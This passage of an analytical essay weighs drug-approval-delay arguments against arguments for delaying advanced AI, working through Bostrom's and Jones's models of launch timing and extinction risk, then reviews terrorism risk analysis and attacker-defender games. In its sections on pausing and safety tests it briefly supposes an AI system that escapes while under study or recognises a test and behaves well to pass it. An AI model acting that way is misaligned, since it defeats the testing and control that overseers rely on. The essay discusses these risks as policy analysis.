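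Expert ratings that Peltzman examined classed fewer than 10 percent of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the 1962 law, and most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline after it. These findings cast doubt on the FDA's objection that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, so the law must have mainly kept out trivial ones.

Senator Gaylord Nelson raised a better objection, that sales are a poor measure of medical value. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should almost never use it. Peltzman replied that a real advance ought to sell better than the average drug. But the doctor who chooses a drug does not pay for it or take it, and often relies on information from the company selling it. If doctors were slow to notice that a drug didn't work, demand could have stayed high for four years and Peltzman would have missed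 the waste.

### Faster reviews after 1992

Later work measured both errors in years of life. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 charged companies fees to apply for drug approval, and in return the FDA accepted review deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used data on sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of this law and its renewals. It found that faster access produced benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

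The second figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the law caused all these withdrawals and that the drugs helped nobody. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

The researchers got the first figure by converting an estimated economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion into years of life, at what works out to $100,000 each, not by counting patients who survived. The gain includes $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies. Counting only the $7 billion to $20 billion gain to consumers would give 70,000 to 200,000 years of life, still more than the upper limit for the harm. But if a year of life is worth $300,000, even the full gain might amount to only 47,000 years. Philipson and Sun made the comparison in dollars. They put the benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion and the maximum safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest benefit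 is only just above the highest cost.

Faster reviews therefore probably did more good than harm. This supports reviewing trial results sooner, but it is weaker evidence for approving drugs after less testing, because the law still required trials.

### How many false approvals to accept

Companies usually design a trial so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether this limit should be the same for every disease. They used Bayesian decision analysis, assigning a probability and an amount of harm to each error (approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one) and choosing the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

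The earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses American data on deaths and disability to score severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. On this scale, rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as harmful per patient as approving a useless drug with side effects. For prostate cancer, where patients already have effective treatments, the ratio is only about 0.7.

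Let c be this ratio, and let d be the expected difference between the trial results of an effective drug and a useless one, in standard errors. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the regulator should approve it when its result exceeds d/2 − ln(c)/d. When the two errors are equally harmful, ln(c) is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two expected results. A higher c lowers the cut-off.

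The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has about 1,000 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.8 and the cut-off about 0.6. A useless drug would pass more than a quarter of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has about 2,400 patients in each group and a cut-off of about 2.25, so a useless drug would pass only about 1.2 percent of the time.

In the 2019 version, the best limit is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 percent is thus far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The 2015 version also gives 16.6 percent for cirrhosis and 1.3 percent for diabetes.

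The results depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the assumed pre-trial chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 percent raises the best limit from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, which makes a useless drug more likely to pass than to fail. The researchers also used the same figure for side effects in every disease. If a drug's side effects were as bad as pancreatic cancer, their formulas would give a limit of only about 3.5 percent. A looser limit might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would lower the chance that a drug works and so call for a stricter limit.

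The FDA has since issued guidance on Bayesian trials, but the change may be modest. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the guidance's first design approach still starts from the rate of false approvals.

### What drug-lag reasoning needs

All these calculations concern a defined product. A drug has a fixed composition, a dose and a stated use, so a trial of some pills is evidence about the next million. The regulator and the company can also agree in advance on what counts as success, such as survival after a year. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, considers this simpler than judging what an AI system does.

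To estimate the harm from a year's delay, analysts also need to know how many people the disease kills under existing treatment. For pancreatic cancer, they can take this figure from health statistics, and it changes slowly enough to use for next year.

Analysts need trials to estimate what share of those deaths the drug would prevent. Those trials are often what delayed the drug, so the harm from delay is easier to estimate afterwards than at the time. Before the trials, analysts have to rely on the success rate of similar drugs.

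The harm from a mistaken approval must also stay largely among the people who take the drug and, as thalidomide showed, their unborn children. The number of patients then limits the damage, and people with a deadly disease can reasonably accept a large risk for themselves. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. If a drug for a rare cancer could injure millions of people without the disease, wrongly approving it could do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

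Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the drug. Withdrawal doesn't help people already injured, but it prevents further injuries, and Philipson and his colleagues could put an upper bound on the harm partly because the dangerous drugs had left the market. Even for medicines this power is imperfect. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the FDA has the most influence over a company before approval and much less once the drug is on sale. Because of this weakness, Wardell wanted closer monitoring of new drugs in return for earlier release. Later proposals for staged licensing developed his idea further.

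## Whether drug-lag reasoning applies to delaying advanced AI

Some opponents of slowing AI down argue much as the critics of slow drug approval did. They argue that advanced AI would find treatments for many people who are dying of disease and old age. Delaying AI would postpone those treatments, and some people would die as a result, even though nobody could name them. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, justifies faster AI largely by the benefits he expects for billions of people alive today, including quicker medical progress.

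Nobody disputes that people are dying. The argument's other steps depend on how much AI would do for medicine and on whether delaying AI would also delay treatments. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that some people would die because of the delay. To show that delay is a mistake, the argument's supporters also have to compare these deaths with the deaths that a delay might prevent.

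### The break-even sum

About 62 million people, or 0.76 percent of humanity, die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths from the day of its release, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.76 percent of the people alive now, while extinction would kill all of them. Counting only present people, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.08 points. For a six-week delay, such as the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, the threshold is at most 0.09 points.

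Whether a delay can achieve this depends on the size of the initial risk. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the worried group's final median estimate was a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If that were the chance of extinction, a year's delay would need to remove only about one twenty-sixth of it. The sceptics' median was 0.12 percent, so even a delay that removed the whole risk would not make up for a year of preventable deaths. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, though, the sceptics should also accept a delay that removed two-thirds of the risk.

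The sum counts every death equally, which is fair if AI also stops ageing, because an 80-year-old and a child would then both lose centuries of life. If AI's medical advances were more modest, the people saved would gain less than the victims of extinction would lose. If a cure gave the average patient ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure would fall from 0.76 to 0.19 points. Any extinction risk the delay adds, for instance by letting a reckless rival take the lead, raises the figure by the same number of points.

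The drug-lag studies were right to count people who died waiting for a treatment. One objection is that the regulator did not harm these people because disease killed them, but a regulator who forbids a treatment does more than decline to help. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one should apply that view to both sides of the comparison, since releasing an AI system that kills people would cause their deaths.

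### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play stays safe, whereas people without superintelligence will go on dying of disease and old age.

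His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

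(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The highest acceptable risk depends on the size of the gain. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, launching it would require (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the limit on the risk x would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent.

Neither threshold settles whether to delay, because launching now can be better than never launching but worse than launching next year. Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and would be 48 percent after a year of safety work. Launching now gives an average of 700 years of life. Waiting gives about 723: one ordinary year, plus a 52 percent chance of 1,400 years for the 99.24 percent of people who survive that year. The regulator should therefore wait, even though a 50 percent risk is far below Bostrom's limit.

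### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes this choice. Let p₀ be the risk of a catastrophic launch today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The launch date that gives present people the longest average life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Waiting helps for as long as a year of safety work removes more risk than the year's ordinary deaths add.

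Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is best. If safety work removes 10 percent a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90 percent a year, it is less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

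He then adds several features of how people value their lives. For an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of eight months. Many economists discount the future, treating a benefit as worth less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the distant centuries count for little, and the best wait rises to two and a half years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, discounting instead favors launching sooner, and people should launch immediately.

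Bostrom's last addition is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Using estimates from health economics, he assumes that doubling a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. The best wait in the same example is then about a year. These changes matter a good deal to a regulator considering a one-year delay, although none of them leads to a wait of decades.

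The assumed death rate matters more. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. That implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his figure of 170,000 a day. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer of the people alive now will die in the next few years than his model implies. With a death rate of 0.76 percent, the eight-month wait in the simplest version of the example becomes about 11 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's method supports much longer delays than those he calculates from the 2.5 percent rate.

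### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom thinks safety research will progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that.

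In Bostrom's model, the best policy for a wide range of starting risks is to pause for a few months or a few years once the system exists. In many cases it is also best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts earlier. A regulator who holds back a finished AI model for a year is pausing at about the stage Bostrom recommends, whereas a ban on training new models would impose the pause earlier.

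The argument assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. During a pause, the first danger stops but the second continues. If a system could escape while researchers were studying it, building it faster would expose people to that danger sooner.

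Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. At the start of the pause, the risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of passing.

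Such tests identify terrible systems quickly but are poor at separating moderate risks. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine tests in ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight in ten. If their risks stayed the same, five passes in a row would multiply the odds that the system being tested is the safer one by only 1.8.

When tests are available, the best plan is to base the launch date on their results instead of fixing it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Being able to respond to the results gives waiting its option value, which Bostrom notes depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on them. The results would also be less informative if a system recognised a test and behaved well to pass it.

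How much a pause achieves depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much this research reduces the risk of catastrophe. His example relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger from a model of a given capability every 2.9 months, reducing it to about one-eighteenth after a year. If the research were only a tenth as productive, a year would remove about a quarter of the danger.

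At an initial extinction risk of 20 percent, both the more and the less productive research would remove well over the break-even 0.76 percentage points. At 1 percent, the more productive research would remove 0.94 points, enough to justify the year's delay, but the less productive research would remove only 0.25. Better evidence about safety research could therefore decide whether people who think the risk is low should favor delay. It matters less for people who think the risk is high, because they would have reason to delay unless the research achieved almost nothing.

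Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, leaving people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance abruptly when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. None of these dangers appears in his formulas, in which a single decision-maker chooses the launch date.

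### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, on which policy should serve the people who already exist. His earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) shows how much depends on this choice. In it, he estimates that stars in our part of the universe could support at least 10²³ human lives at a time, so each second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which might seem an overwhelming argument for speed.

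The essay draws the opposite conclusion for anyone who counts possible future people equally. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one percent of a billion years. In the break-even calculation for present people, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 16 months.

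The two papers are consistent. In the 2003 essay, Bostrom already wrote that someone concerned only with existing people should put more emphasis on speed if some of those people might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. The later paper works out this case and leaves the case that includes future generations for later work. Bostrom has since said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete moral position, and that he examined it as one part of a more plausible position.

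In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as the mere results of a calculation. Bostrom did put the restriction in his subtitle, and working out what a moral view implies is ordinary philosophy. But he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations do not count. A policymaker could easily remember the analogy without that condition.

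Häggström also objects that existing people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He himself cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves out such preferences. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want cures for their grandparents. That argument does not cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

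Even a modest concern for future generations lowers the break-even figure. If people give all future generations together the same weight as everyone alive today, extinction becomes twice as bad while the harm from a year's delay stays about the same, so the figure falls from 0.76 to 0.38 points. If they give the future nine times the weight of the present, it falls to 0.08. These results don't depend on accepting the figure of ten trillion lives a second.

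Barnett replies that people almost never ask about the next billion years when they make other decisions. This is a fair objection to letting the distant future outweigh everything else, but a weaker one to giving the future moderate weight, since most other decisions do not risk ending it.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for economic growth. In his first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. An American consumes about $40,000 a year and, judging by what people pay to reduce their risk of death, values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. Another year of AI use is worthwhile if the growth exceeds the risk times this ratio. At first, 10 percent growth exceeds 6 percent (1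 percent × 6), so people should use the AI. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

In Jones's model, how long people should use the AI depends on η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes uses the same kind of formula. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, people should use the AI for 40 years if η is 1. They become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, they should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

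In his second model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk when people adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10 percent or, in the extreme case, immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case, in percent.

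| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer life has no such limit in the model. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate raises the value of the future from 50 discounted years to about 67. This alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent, by the same reasoning as Bostrom's inequality. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

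When Jones gives the distant future much more weight and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 percent, which seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste". The risk rises because future generations would also live twice as long, and a society that rejected AI would lose those extra years forever. A society that waited a year would lose only one year of the benefit. The result is therefore an argument against giving up AI permanently, but it gives almost no support to opposing a short delay.

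Jones says that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it can't. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. He later found an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses, and in the corrected version, pausing is optimal in some cases. Jones does not consider his results predictions or recommendations, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

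Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Each person's chance of dying is the same, but many people would judge the two differently, as Jones acknowledges. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's basic formula favours a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. By the same standard, people should approve a treatment that is certain to kill 32 percent of humanity and lets the rest live for centuries. Hardly anyone would, partly because the treatment sacrifices some people for others, whereas everyone shares the risk of extinction. But the treatment, unlike extinction, would leave survivors who could have descendants.

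### How quickly cures would arrive

The strongest evidence on AI and medicine concerns the drug rentosertib. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

In an earlier trial with 71 patients, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres after 12 weeks among those on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on a placebo, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes the side effects as manageable. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. In July 2026 the company announced a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes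 before approval.

*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the drug's target at the end of 2019 and expects approval in September 2030 if all goes well, a total of nearly 11 years. Its chief executive says that AI has cut the time needed to find a drug candidate to between 9 and 18 months, but that after this "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each at about 50 sites. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and to have the first results by December 2029.

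If finding rentosertib took 18 months, an AI that found it instantly would have brought approval forward by at most that long. A much more capable AI might also shorten testing, by designing drugs with effects large enough for small trials to detect, or by predicting side effects well enough for regulators to require fewer tests. But observing a drug's effects over a year still takes a year, and a treatment for ageing might take much longer to test. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach patients around the world. Treatments from AGI would face at least some of the same obstacles, yet in his main models the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

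A year's delay could cause many deaths even if slow trials meant that AI's benefits arrived gradually. Suppose AI would prevent 5 percent of deaths in its first year, 10 percent in its second, and so on until it prevented all of them in the twentieth. A year's delay would postpone every step, so in each of twenty years, 5 percent of the usual deaths would occur that AI would otherwise have prevented. That adds up to a full year's deaths. With slow trials, the deaths caused by the delay come later and are harder to trace, but there are no fewer of them.

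Delaying advanced AI would cause fewer deaths if something else is already holding up the cures. If hospitals can run only a limited number of trials and already have more promising drugs than they can test, getting another thousand candidates a year earlier will save few people. The delay would also cause fewer deaths if ordinary medical research would have found some of the same cures soon afterwards. And many people die of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent, because they are poor or live far from a clinic. AI might help them by making care cheaper or their countries richer, but they do not need a new discovery. It is therefore hard to believe that a year's delay would cause as many deaths as occur in a full year, although nobody knows what the right fraction is.

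### Whether narrower AI could deliver them

Insilico developed rentosertib using software built for drug discovery. A regulator who held back a general-purpose frontier model for a year would not interrupt the drug's trial or stop Insilico from looking for other drugs. To that extent, the argument from medicine supports medical AI but does not require releasing the most capable general systems.

If specialised systems could provide four-fifths of the medical progress expected from the general model during the delay, the break-even figure would fall from 0.76 points to 0.15. A delay that exempted medical systems would then be close to a risk-superior move, since it would reduce the danger from general systems while keeping most of the cures.

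Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough from narrower AI, or from research without AI, could push the best launch date back considerably. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer and most people now alive could still expect to benefit. But he thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is decades away, and he does not estimate their probability. The comparison depends heavily on that probability, because the more lives narrower systems can save, the fewer are lost by delaying superintelligence.

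Some medical progress may require general intelligence. A system that could plan experiments, read all of biology and work out why a treatment failed would have many of the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous. Specialised systems are not always safe either, since knowledge of how to design a medicine can also help someone design a poison. A company could release a general model to a few hospitals and laboratories under supervision, which would keep some of the medical benefit with less risk than a public launch. Limiting the release would do little to prevent a catastrophe if the system could escape.

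### Who accepts the risk

A surgeon operates only if the patient agrees, and a failed operation kills only that patient, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

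His guess about their preferences may be wrong, and the objection also applies in part to delay. A patient with pulmonary fibrosis has not agreed to wait another year for a treatment. If a majority votes for the delay, those who die because of it have been outvoted, just like people whom a majority exposes to a dangerous launch. Majority consent makes either choice more legitimate, but it doesn't remove the conflict between people who need AI soon and people who can wait.

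Even people who agree about the facts could differ widely in how much risk they should accept. Suppose successful AI would give each person another 20 years. By Bostrom's inequality, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80 percent (1 − 5/25), while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent (1 − 60/80). Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain, so giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch. Jones's first model also implies that people in poor countries should accept more risk for growth. But he warns, in the SIEPR article, that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

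Patients with different tolerances for risk can make separate choices. A dying patient can take an experimental drug while a healthy neighbour refuses it, and the neighbour is no worse off. The drug-lag calculations depended on this. With superintelligence, the 85-year-old who would accept an 80 percent risk and the 20-year-old who would accept 25 percent must face the same launch. A person's willingness to take a risk for a cure is normally a good reason to let them take it, but a much weaker reason to impose it on everyone else.

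## Strategic adversaries who respond to precautions

People who want to misuse an AI system can see the restrictions placed on it and look for ways around them. A year's delay in approving a drug, by contrast, changes neither how the drug works nor how many people have the disease. The risk of misuse is endogenous, meaning that its probability or size depends on the policy chosen and on how others respond to it. The shoppers who bought fewer vegetables after a pesticide ban also made a risk endogenous, but they were not trying to defeat the ban.

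A virus, unlike a pesticide residue, responds to precautions such as vaccines. It changes by random mutation, and strains that escape a vaccine spread more easily than others only once doctors start using it. A strategic adversary, by contrast, can study a precaution before it takes effect, compare other ways to attack and choose one that the defender has neglected.

*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) places risks on a spectrum by how much they react to preventive measures. Earthquakes and asteroids, which do not react, are at one end. Pathogens and terrorists are at the other, along with law-abiding companies, which adjust to regulations over time. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack planes, and after governments put concrete barriers around embassies, terrorists used larger bombs. An official American profile of the typical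 terrorist covered only men, which gave terrorist groups a reason to recruit women.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to compare possible targets. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. If analysts put the chance of an attack on a bridge this year at 2 percent, the chance of success at 50 percent and the loss at 1,000 lives, the risk is 10 lives a year.

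The formula works well for floods, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The threat is the volume of water in the river, which engineers estimate from decades of records. The vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails, which they can calculate from the height of the water and the strength of the soil. They can check their models against past floods. People do respond to levees by building on the land behind them, but floods, unlike attacks, are not aimed at the weakest defense.

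Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. Suppose an attack would succeed 20 percent of the time on the half of days when guards are alert, and 80 percent of the time on the half when they are careless. The average vulnerability is 50 percent, but an attacker who waits for a careless day succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the formula understates the risk. Cox adds that the inputs are subjective, that summing the scores for separate targets does not give the total risk, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget between defences.

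A risk estimate can become wrong because an attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because defenders may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they may be too difficult, and picks the third. The attacks the experts considered most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might choose whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, which would make their prediction come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

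Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker may also know things the defender doesn't. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success, attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. Since B looks like the attacker's better choice, heavy protection against B should save 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 for light protection against both.

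Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and tries A if it wouldn't. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both now saves 576,000, because it also covers the cases in which he turns to A. The defender's estimates of 30 and 60 percent were correct, but they led to the wrong defence because they left out what the attacker could learn.

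Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders. Brown and Cox invent a set of 2,111 attacks in which type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B only 11 percent, so a defender would guard against A. But skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and unskilled attackers most of the B attacks. B was easier for both groups: skilled attackers succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and 91 percent of their B attacks, and unskilled attackers in 5 percent of A and 10 percent of B. If better defences against A make everyone switch to B and these rates hold, the overall success rate rises from 29 to 49 percent. However, the 91 percent comes from only eleven attacks, which skilled attackers may have chosen because they were unusually easy. A defender with real data like these should expect a smaller rise.

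Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, but invented examples cannot show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice.

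The National Research Council's committee took a more moderate view, accepting that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence but considering it inadequate to multiply them for terrorism. Analysts could in principle allow for correlations by using conditional probabilities, such as the chance of success given that the attacker has waited for a careless day. But they would still miss how making one target less vulnerable changes the threat to others. The committee therefore recommended that the department explore models of how attackers decide, in place of fixed probabilities. It found only the department's methods for natural disasters adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether the others were valid.

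### Closing one of two routes

Suppose that 80 percent of past attacks came by one route, with an expected loss of 50, and 20 percent came by another, with an expected loss of 45. The average loss is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 45 = 49. If the defender closes the first route, attackers can switch to the second, and if they all do, the average loss falls only to 45, a saving of 4. A defender who treated the 80 and 20 percent as fixed would instead calculate an average loss of 9, a saving of 40.

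Some attackers may give up instead. If a fraction s of those who would have used the first route switch to the second, the average loss per planned attack is 9 + 36s. If half switch, it is 27. If closing the first route does harm equivalent to a loss of 10 per planned attack, closing it is worthwhile as long as fewer than five-sixths switch.

This distinguishes responses that cancel a precaution from those that only weaken it. If L₁ is the expected loss by the closed route and L₂ the expected loss by the open one, the share of the apparent benefit that remains is 1 − s × L₂/L₁. If everyone in the example switches, that share is 1 − 45/50, or a tenth. A response cancels the precaution if s × L₂/L₁ equals 1 and makes it harmful if the product is greater than 1, which can happen only if the open route is more damaging than the closed one. That is possible because attackers may have preferred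 the closed route for other reasons, such as convenience or publicity.

For ordinary crime, displacement is usually far from complete. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better lighting and locks. It found displacement in 26 percent of observations and the opposite, a fall in crime that spread beyond the protected place or target, in 27 percent. A determined terrorist is more likely to switch targets or methods than an opportunistic burglar, so these figures are a poor guide to the worst attacks, but they are a reason not to assume that every precaution just moves the harm elsewhere.

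### Attacker-defender games

Cox recommends a two-stage model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best given that response. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes such a game. The attacker sees the defences and attacks the target for which the chance of success multiplied by the target's value to him is highest. The defender does not know how much the attacker values each target but can assign probabilities to the possible values.

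Bier showed that a target can be too secure. For example, suppose that an attack on either a warehouse or a hospital would succeed half the time. The attacker values success at 10 for the warehouse and 8 for the hospital, so an attack is worth 5 to him on average at the warehouse and 4 at the hospital, and he attacks the warehouse. The defender would lose 20 from a successful attack on the warehouse and 100 from one on the hospital, so her expected loss is 10. If guards cut the chance of success at the warehouse to 30 percent, an attack there is worth 3 to the attacker. He attacks the hospital instead, and her expected loss rises to 50. Unless she can move the guards to the hospital, she would do better without them.

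So far the attacker always attacks something. Bier then adds a cost of attacking, which might include the risk of retaliation or the loss of foreign aid. If this cost is 4.5 in the example, the guards at the warehouse prevent any attack, because neither target is now worth attacking. The same guards can therefore raise the expected loss fivefold or eliminate it, depending on the attacker's cost, which the defender may not know.

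Bier also considers a technology so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 storeys could use it. If terrorists attacked 99-storey buildings instead, the owners of the tallest buildings would benefit but society would gain very little. Owners who decide separately tend to spend too much on such measures, because each counts the risk shifted to a neighbour as a gain. Computer owners may instead spend too little on security, because part of the benefit goes to other people, whose computers don't catch viruses from the protected one.

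Protecting many similar targets one at a time achieves little, and Bier suggests that making attacks harder or more expensive may work better. She also finds that defenders usually prefer to make their defences public, since only defences the attacker can see can deter him or steer him elsewhere.

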